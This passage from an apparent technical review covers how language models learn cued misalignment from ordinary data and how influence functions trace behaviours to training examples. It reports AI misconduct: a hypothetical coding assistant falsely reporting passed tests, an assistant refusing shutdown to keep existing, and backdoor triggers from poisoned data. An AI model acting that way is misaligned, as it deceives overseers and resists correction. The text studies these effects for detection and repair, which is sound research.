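Training on only poisonous recipes spreads half of the harm to ordinary prompts, roughly as in standard emergent misalignment. Mixing in safe recipes pushes the general weight back to zero, so the fish weight has to grow to fit the poisonous ones. Training on the safe recipes afterward removes the general part but leaves the fish weight unchanged. The real models lost far more of the cued behavior than this, perhaps because harmless chat and code-like prompts have more in common than two features can represent.

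The toy model assumes that a poisonous recipe and harmful advice about money come from the same score. If so, conditional misalignment is a general rule that applies only under a narrow condition. The results don't establish this assumption, because a model that compared prompts with stored recipes might also respond more strongly to a question about the maritime industry than to an ordinary question, just because the maritime question is more similar to the fish recipes.

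Conversely, ordinary chat could suppress a behavior that is otherwise general, making it a masked disposition. Dubiński and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training with chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents. Testing the models outside the situations that the safety training covered was enough to reveal it, without any special cue.

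In the same way, features of the billing sessions could have become a cue for the coding assistant's *honest* reports.

### How cues arise in ordinary data

Developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, each with its own purpose. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to treat an accidental feature of one dataset as a cue for the behavior that dataset teaches. They studied Tülu 3, whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. When a question uses elaborate language like this, Tülu 3 sometimes answers with code that nobody asked for.

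Another chunk trains the model to correct users who are wrong. It includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 also learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these questions, or added questions with true premises, the models denied true inventions less often. Leaving out the rest of the chunk also reduced the denials, so the 250 questions were not the only cause. Here too the model applies the behavior to inventions it never saw in training, but mainly when the question has the same form as the training questions.

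The cue that triggers a behavior can be very hard to identify. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, often told users that correct sums were wrong. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in which wordings produced the error. Testing only one of these two questions would have given an error rate of either 100% or 0%.

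The content of the data can also affect a model's behavior through what it implies about the speaker. Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported several such cases in 2025 and called them *weird generalization*. In the best-known case, recounted in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a model learned outdated bird names and then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reproduced another case by training Qwen3-14B to name a former German city, such as Danzig, whenever a user asked for a place related to a number. The model then brought up German nationalism and the Nazi era, though the training data mentioned neither.

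In one of the original cases, the cue is a request for an unusual answer format. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that made this request, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. A filter for harmful examples would probably have passed all 90. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained this way, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time if the question asked for that format, and behaved normally if it didn't.

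In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on appropriate advice about selecting farm animals by sex. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, but stayed below 2% on the eight standard questions. The test questions were worded much like the training examples, which may have inflated the effect. In a similar experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, so shared words were only part of the cue. General safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment in that experiment, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one, but good answers about the affected subject did.

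Reading the data is an unreliable way to predict what a model will learn from it. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets that looked ordinary but caused one of eight unexpected behaviors. They showed some of these datasets to machine-learning researchers, and in 63% of trials the researchers correctly identified a behavior that the data caused. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and a leading language model was right in 86% of trials. Because the search looked for surprising datasets, these figures don't show how common such effects are. The effects do also happen by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

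### Testing the false reports across many cues

The engineers could check their corrected assistant by varying possible cues. They would start with features common in either the sessions that contained false reports or the corrected sessions. Suppose they choose six: the billing project, a particular testing program, a request to wrap up quickly, a one-line limit on the closing message, a deadline, and an earlier complaint from the user. Each can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations. Running each combination 50 times, always with failed tests in the log, takes 3,200 sessions. Testing one feature at a time would take fewer sessions, but it would miss a behavior that needs two of them together.

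The uncorrected assistant should go through the same sessions. If it never misreported under some combination of cues, an honest report from the corrected assistant is no evidence that the correction spread to that combination. Additional sessions in which every test passes would show whether the corrected assistant now reports failures that didn't happen.

The engineers should also include instructions that seem to forbid false reports, because forbidding a behavior can trigger it. Evidence for this comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that accounts for a bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models gave their name as Hitler at most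 1% of the time without the instruction, but nearly always with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behavior back at substantial rates. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some of the models but produced a rate of 90% in others, although they differed only because of randomness in training. The results of even a thorough set of tests on one assistant may therefore not apply to a retrained copy.

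Instead of testing a fixed set of combinations, the engineers could use SURF, Murray and colleagues' search tool, to look for closing messages that contradict the log. SURF describes prompts by their attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", and writes about 360 new prompts per round from combinations of these. It then favors attributes from the prompts that produced the worst answers. This would probably find failures faster than testing a fixed set, but SURF can only combine attributes on its list.

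If all 3,200 sessions produced honest reports, the engineers could be fairly confident that the average rate of false reports over these combinations was below about 0.1%. For any single combination, 50 honest reports would still be compatible with a false-report rate of almost 6%. The result would also provide little evidence about a seventh feature they hadn't thought of.

Testing on randomly chosen sessions could include that feature by chance, but this takes many sessions if the feature is rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the calculation. If a cue occurs in a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, the chance that $m$ random inputs all lack it is

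$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

If a cue occurs once in 1,000 inputs, an evaluator needs to try about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the assistant misreports in only a tenth of the sessions with the cue, the evaluator needs about 30,000 to have the same chance of seeing a false report. Yet a customer whose projects all contain the cue would see a false report in about one of every ten sessions with failed tests.

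No finite number of sessions can prove that the behavior is absent, because an assistant could report honestly in all of them and misreport in one that nobody tried. Srivastava also proves that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, someone could build a model with a trigger that no practical test of its answers would find. Cues that a model picks up from ordinary data are unlikely to be that well hidden, and developers who have the training data can at least search it for possible cues.

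The engineers may also find candidate features by having the model describe its own behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small addition that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own unusual behavior. They tried it on seven models with hidden behaviors, including a copy of the one trained on poisonous fish recipes, and got some correct descriptions from every one. But across these and a control model, 29% of answers described a distinctive behavior other than the one they were looking for. The engineers could use such descriptions to choose a seventh feature, then run the sessions to find out whether it matters.

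## How influence functions work and when they can be trusted

The engineers could also start from a single false report and look for the training sessions that taught the assistant to write it. Retraining the assistant without each session in turn, as counterfactual memorization requires, would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates the result of each retraining from the gradients of the existing model. Statisticians introduced the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

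### Deriving the formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Their derivation starts from the average loss over $N$ training examples,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $z_i$ for one example. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. No small change can lower it further, so the gradient there is zero.

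Now add an example $z$ that counts only a little, with weight $\epsilon$. The lowest point moves to new weights $\theta^*(\epsilon)$, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so we can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ the result is

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

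$H$ is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope of the average loss for one weight changes as another weight moves. Finally, let $f(\theta)$ be the query, a number that describes the output we want to trace, such as the log-probability of the false report. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the query is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

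The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient, with the minus sign, is the example's push on each weight. The inverse Hessian turns this push into how far the weights move before the rest of the training data stops them. The query gradient turns that movement into a change in the output. Multiplying the influence by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding one more copy of the example, and multiplying by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing one.

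### A case with two weights

Suppose the assistant's score for a false report is $w_1 + w_2$, where each weight is measured as a change from its trained value. The first weight responds to words that occur in every test log. The second responds only to the rare label "flaky", which marks tests that fail now and then. Let the average loss be $2w_1^2 + 0.25w_2^2$ plus a constant, which gives a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. The query gradient is (1, 1), because raising either weight by one raises the score by one.

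| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (−2, −0.2) | (−0.4, −1) |
| Inner product with the query gradient, sign reversed | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| Influence | 2/4 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4/4 + 1/0.5 = 2.1 |

The plain inner product ranks session A above session B because A pushes hard on the first weight. But all the other sessions also depend on that weight, and they keep it from moving far. Few sessions depend on the second weight, so B's smaller push moves it further. With 1,000 sessions, adding a second copy of B would raise the score by about 0.002.

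So gradient similarity describes the effect of a single training step, while an influence function describes where the weights settle after the other examples' gradients counteract the change. The inverse Hessian gives extra weight to flat directions, where Merullo and colleagues expected to find stored cases, so influence functions should in principle be good at finding them.

### What changes for large networks

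The derivation assumes that the lowest point exists, that there is only one, and that training has reached it. Large networks usually break all three assumptions. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so some directions have no curvature and the Hessian has no inverse. In the example, a curvature of 0 for the second weight would mean dividing by zero.

Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting, so the average gradient is not zero and some curvatures may be negative. If the second curvature were −0.5, session B's influence would change from 2.1 to −1.9.

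Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the method's error in neural networks to these problems. They showed that the version people use in practice estimates something else, which they named the *proximal Bregman response*. Start from the present weights $\theta^s$, whether or not training has finished, and find the weights that minimize

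$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The middle term rewards a better fit to the new example. The first is a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, and for a language model's usual loss it measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the present ones. The last term is a penalty for moving the weights, and $\lambda$, the damping, sets its strength. For a small $\epsilon$, the weights move in proportion to

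$$-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^s).$$

This formula is the old one with $G + \lambda I$ in place of the Hessian. $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the network itself. $G$ has no negative curvatures, and the damping adds $\lambda$ to each curvature, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as exact, but for a different object.

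Influence functions estimate a small adjustment to a finished model, and the adjusted model may differ a lot from one that never saw the example. Grosse and colleagues expect the estimate to miss large reorganizations during training. For a network that has grokked clock arithmetic, it could describe how the finished network would adjust to one more copy of a sum, but not how that sum had helped the network move from stored answers to the angle method. This limitation matters more for learning where a behavior came from than for learning what the present model's computations have in common.

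### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even $G$ is far too big to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has a trillion entries. K-FAC, the approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to find flat directions, reduces this in three steps:

1. It treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of $G$ per layer.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation coming into it multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients vary independently. The block then splits into two small tables, $A$ for the activations and $S$ for the output gradients. For the layer above, they have two million entries in total.
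3. To apply the inverse to a gradient, arranged as a table $V$ with the same shape as the layer's weights, it computes $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. This requires inverting only the two small tables.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the squared activation and the squared output gradient are both 2 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest. Each averages 1, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 1 × 1 = 1, but the average of their product is 2. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each one from the full gradients. It then adds the damping to each curvature and divides by the result.

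The gradients for these tables come from answers sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the training text. After fitting the tables, a researcher applies the inverse to the query gradient once and takes its inner product with the gradient of each candidate example. Most of the remaining computation goes into the candidate gradients. Computing one for every passage in the pre-training data would take about as much computation as pre-training itself, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the data. They also left out the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text.

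They compared EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response, which they computed by further training. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC matched this response more closely than plain inner products did, and about as closely as a much slower method. This supports using EK-FAC to approximate the response, but they acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the response explains what happened in training.

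### Retraining as a check

The standard test for that is to change the training data, retrain, and compare the real change with the predicted one. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes two common forms. In one, researchers train 100 copies of a small model, each on half of the data. They add up the influence scores of the examples in each half and check whether the totals correctly rank the copies by their loss on a test passage. In the other, they remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain. They must compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples, because removing any examples can change a model.

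Retraining also has weaknesses. Chance differences between runs can hide the effect of a single example, and a retrained network may find a different solution, as happened when Hu and colleagues withheld a square of sums.

### The reliability debate

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the best-known negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7b on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For harmful answers from the models, they then checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20. When half of the data was harmful, this worked for 82.5–95% of the answers. When only 8% was harmful, accuracy fell to 0.1–7.3% for Llama and 10–21.2% for Mistral. Choosing the example with the most similar internal activity instead had an accuracy of 97.7% for Llama and 96% for Mistral.

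Li and colleagues attributed the poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behavior. They suggested that earlier successes had depended on the particular cases studied.

Scores this low are hard to dismiss, but the test did not include K-FAC or EK-FAC. It also assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential, which favors any method based on resemblance.

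In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues avoided that assumption by retraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They studied only test items that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, so the removed sentences had clearly mattered. To rank the training sentences, they compared each one's influence on the correct test sentence with its influence on an incorrect version.

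For quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "The boy hurt himself". A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method in most other cases.

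Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods and found K-FAC the most consistent and gradient similarity the weakest. But *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple first-order scores match or beat standard influence functions, though they get worse when the data differ a lot from the test. The type of training may explain the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues studied pre-training, and cite work on fine-tuning in which the curvature correction often made little difference. They also trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of their results.

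*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the 2024 paper, now explains part of the disagreement differently. It argues that the methods often estimate different quantities. In a simple classifier where everything could be calculated accurately, the ranking of examples by the effect of one training step had almost nothing in common with the ranking by the effect of settling at a new optimum, a difference that better approximations can't remove.

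The results also depend on the choice of query. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions, including some poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The experiment used TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities from several points in training, to find the poisoned examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored about 0.1, TracIn scored 0.481 when the query was the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when it was the model's score for the answer token alone. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by the answer-token query and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. For the coding assistant, a good query would be the score for "passed" in the closing message, because the loss on the whole message mostly measures words that are the same in true and false reports.

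### Why stored cases and rules can both score near zero

A session that the assistant has already fitted almost perfectly has almost no gradient, so its influence can look small even if the assistant depends on it heavily. In theory, the inverse Hessian can partly compensate, because a direction that only this session uses also has almost no curvature. But damping sets a minimum curvature, which limits this compensation.

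For example, suppose one weight affects only one session out of 1,000, and the score for the false message equals this weight. If the assistant has memorized the session so well that it gives the false message a probability of 0.999, the score is 6.9. Without the session, training would leave the weight at its starting value of 0, so removing the session would lower the score by 6.9. The formula estimates a drop of 1 without damping and 0.01 with a damping of 0.0001. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature, which shrinks the estimate most in the flattest directions, where the memorized cases may be stored. TracIn may have worked well on the poisoned examples because it includes earlier points in training, when the model had not yet fitted them.

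Influence functions also miss general rules supported by many redundant examples, because they treat the effect of removing a group as the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. In the earlier linear model with 300 false-report logs, removing any one of them lowers the score on a new log by about 0.00002. Adding up all 300 effects predicts a drop of 0.006, but removing all 300 logs lowers the score by 0.99.

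Real estimates have the same bias. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing sets of examples even in logistic regression, a very simple model, when the number of weights is close to or greater than the number of examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* deals with redundancy by removing whole groups of sentences. This required retraining 270 models, which was practical because each had only 67 million weights. However, the check does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

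Low scores for every billing session would therefore not show that the false reports come from a rule.

### Influence changes during training

The usual formula gives one score per example, calculated at the end of training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (ICLR 2026), Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show that an example can help at one stage of training and do harm at another. They trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. While it was first learning to distinguish animals from plants, the "dog" example helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it had to distinguish mammals from birds, the "dog" example made it worse on "sparrow".

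Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training confirmed the change of sign. Removing examples for only short periods had the largest effect when the estimated influence peaked.

These estimates come from a method described in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Instead of computing an inverse Hessian, the method randomly varies the weights around their current values and measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. It can therefore be used at any point in training.

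The same thing happens in language models. In Pythia, a public series of models with copies saved throughout training, learning to predict opening brackets very early on also helped the models predict closing brackets, and vice versa. This soon reversed as the models learned to tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues also gave extra weight to repeated sequences while training a small language model. This made the circuit that continues such sequences form faster, and the effect was much larger when they added the weight as the circuit was starting to form than when they added it earlier.

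Methods such as TracIn, which add up effects over training, can miss an example that mattered a lot if its help at one stage cancels its harm at another. If engineers instead calculate influence only at the end of training, a session that first taught the assistant to report success might by then have little influence, or the opposite influence.

### Reweighting and rewriting

If influence scores are right, removing or repeating the top-ranked examples should change the behavior in the predicted direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) on four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They studied whether the models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen this behavior most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. Then they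 retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order.

Deleting the selected examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, little better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. But keeping the questions and rewriting the responses clearly changed the behavior. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

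They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the model's safety score was 0.841 without any intervention. The columns show which examples they changed:

| Change | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
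| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting examples twice moved the score slightly in the wrong direction for both selected groups. Rewriting the selected examples to comply had by far the largest effect, but rewriting random examples in the same way also did a lot of damage. On another set of harmful requests, the random examples did almost as much damage as the selected ones (0.346 against 0.334).

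Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can find good places to intervene even when reweighting has little effect. This seems right, but a rewritten example teaches the model something new, so its effect is not evidence that the original example caused the behavior. Rewriting works like an insertion test, and rewriting may succeed mainly because the selected questions resemble the test questions. The engineers could use influence scores to choose which sessions to correct, and the corrections might work well even if those sessions had not taught the assistant to misreport.

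They would also need to check for side effects. Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples predicted to strengthen refusal so that the model refused. Its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous then fell from 0.516 to 0.252, because it refused many of those too.

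## What influence functions have found in language models

Deleting the training examples with the highest influence scores may change little, but reading them can still show whether they repeat the model's output or share only a theme or method with it. Researchers have tried this on conversations, facts, arithmetic, grammar and harmful advice.

### Shared words and shared themes

In the founding study of influence functions in large language models, Grosse and colleagues took replies from an early AI assistant and searched for the pre-training passages that most influenced them. They did this in four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In the best-known case, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused and said it would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

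In the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another, about Israeli coalition politics, included the claim that a government had "no right to continue existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew has to leave. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share few words with the refusal but have a similar theme of wanting to go on living.

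Other queries showed the same contrast. For an arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, the most influential passages for the smallest model included a legal text about the clips that hold up an elevator, while those for the largest model included worked solutions to other math problems. Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but more in larger ones.

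Influence depends on which features two texts share inside the model. So the desert story and the refusal probably share some features in the largest model, as they would if one general rule covered both. The smallest model seems to have linked the refusal to other texts mainly through particular phrases.

The method may make models look more or less abstract than they are. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether such passages were errors or real influences, so their examples may overstate how abstract the models are. On the other hand, *Concept Influence* argues that measuring influence on a single output favors passages with the same words, even when the researcher wants to understand a broader behavior. It cites earlier work in which a simple keyword search found the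 sources of facts at least as well as influence methods did.

Its remedy is to replace the output in the influence formula with a concept:

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the model's internal activity at one layer, and $v$ is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". The rest of the formula stays the same, so the scores estimate which training examples would make the concept more active. If engineers had such a direction for misreporting, they could trace the habit itself instead of one message about forty tests, and the word "forty" alone should then do less to raise a session's score.

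### Copying, imitation and planning

The assistant's refusal could have come about in at least three ways. The model could have copied it from the training data, whole or in pieces. It could have imitated how characters in such situations usually talk, which is the explanation Grosse and colleagues argue for. Or it could have planned the refusal by working out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching some goal.

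Their evidence against copying is fairly strong. They searched for training passages that shared many distinctive words with the assistant's replies, which should have turned up near-copies, but they found no clear case of copying apart from deliberate quotations. To check that the method could detect memorized text at all, they tried six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address. For each one, the 100 most influential training passages all contained a near-identical text.

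The influence on ordinary replies also came from many sources. Grosse and colleagues scale their scores so that 1 means one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. Among eight outputs whose scores they plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10%, were rare, and none exceeded 1. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of ten million passages, that share is spread over 100,000 of them.

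However, a high score does not reliably indicate a stored case. For Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, the top passage quoted it exactly but scored only 0.009, while an article about designing safe AI agents scored 0.126 for a reply on a related theme. Tolstoy's line is short and appears in many places, so one more copy probably has little effect. The content of the top passages showed which text was memorized, but the size of the scores would have been misleading.

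The evidence against planning is weaker. In two other replies, the assistant spoke like an AI that wanted power or resources, and the most influential passages for the largest model were almost all articles about the dangers of advanced AI. None dealt with complex plans. But Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to plan from many passages, each with too little influence to rank near the top. They prefer imitation mainly because it is the simpler explanation. They also calculated the scores on pre-trained models, while the replies came from a larger model further trained as an assistant. The results may therefore explain how such a reply became possible, but not why the assistant gave it.

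This kind of imitation doesn't depend on one passage or a few close ones, so it isn't a stored case. But it isn't necessarily a general rule of resisting shutdown either. The model may have learned how fictional computers talk, and may talk that way only when a prompt sounds like a story about one.

### Influence that depends on word order

Even the largest model's generalization was surprisingly limited by word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, Grosse and colleagues invented the Republic of Astrobia, with Zorald Pfaff as its first president, and measured how much various sentences would influence the model's ability to complete that fact.

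Rewording a sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the name came last, but putting the name first greatly reduced it. Deleting the office from the sentence left the remaining influence unchanged, so it came from the name alone, not the fact. Translation showed a similar effect. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on another English-to-Mandarin translation. With the order reversed, its influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 of a passage with only the Mandarin.

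Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. A sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" would then change how the model reads the name, but not how the model predicts it. If so, the model learns "after this description, write this name", which is much narrower than learning that the name and the description refer to the same person. Since influence functions describe only small changes to a finished model, full training might still connect the two directions.

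In the company's case, a bug report that quotes a false message and then shows the failing log might have little influence on what the assistant writes *after* a log, even though the report contains the same information as a session.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compare stored cases with rules more directly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 5 million pre-training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math problems. The math problems involved doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

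If a model solves every slope problem by the same procedure, a document that helps with one should help with the others. Ruis and colleagues tested this by comparing the influence scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and math task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another problem of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

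The similar wording of the math problems doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation between them. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the math problems but needed no reasoning, the correlations mostly disappeared. Some of the correlation between math problems did seem to come from how the models laid out their steps.

They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

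| | 7-billion-weight model | 35-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Math problems with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For the slope problems, explanations of the method appeared instead. Documents containing the formula for a slope, or code to calculate one, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

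Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve facts but apply general procedures to math. At least for simple sums, the correlations are better evidence for this than the missing answers are. A sum like 7 − 4 = 3 occurs in so many documents that no single one would have much influence, even if the model had memorized the answer. Ruis and colleagues also found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems elsewhere in their sample, so the model could have learned them there.

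They also consider the opposite possibility, that the models rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and because it would be odd for a model to learn simple subtraction from rare texts.

The models may also do both at once, following a general procedure from step to step but recalling the individual sums. This would fit the sheep problem, where Merullo and colleagues' edit spoiled only the final sum.

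In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the positive influence on math problems than on factual answers. If facts are stored cases, we would expect the opposite, with a few documents accounting for most of the influence on a factual answer. A single document did, on average, have more influence on factual answers than on reasoning, relative to how much information the answer contained. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. The finding could also be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated math problem had nothing to do with the problem, but under either explanation, concentrated influence isn't a reliable sign of a stored case.

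### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

When studying grammar, researchers can separate direct examples from indirect ones because they can specify which sentences contain a construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, published in October 2026, covers 15 grammatical phenomena. One is the choice of pronoun. A model should give "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "herself".

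For each phenomenon, the researchers used hand-written filters to set aside every training sentence that contained it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained the model from the same starting weights. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

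The damage was also mostly limited to the phenomenon whose indirect evidence was removed. Accuracy on that phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points, compared with a median of 0.3 when the evidence removed was for another phenomenon. The average loss from removing another phenomenon's evidence was 2.2 points when the two phenomena belonged to the same grammatical category, such as subject–verb agreement, and 0.4 points when they belonged to different categories.

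The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Their word overlap with the test sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences, but they met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random sentences' rate. For example, one influential sentence for the pronoun test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has no clause like "who left Victoria" but has a plural subject with a matching pronoun.

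This suggests that the model learned a set of narrow rules. Stored sentences would probably not help so much with new sentences that share few of their words, and if the model had learned a single rule for all of grammar, removing any of the evidence would have hurt its performance. But a model may need certain sentences to learn a rule without storing them. The test sentences also came from templates, and the filters may have let some direct examples through.

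The size of the drop in accuracy may show how much a model depends on a small part of its data. Accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had learned poorly. The word "only" was an exception. The original models got 82% of its test items right, but removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random sentences did. The engineers could face the same problem if their assistant did well on every honesty test only because of a small group of sessions.

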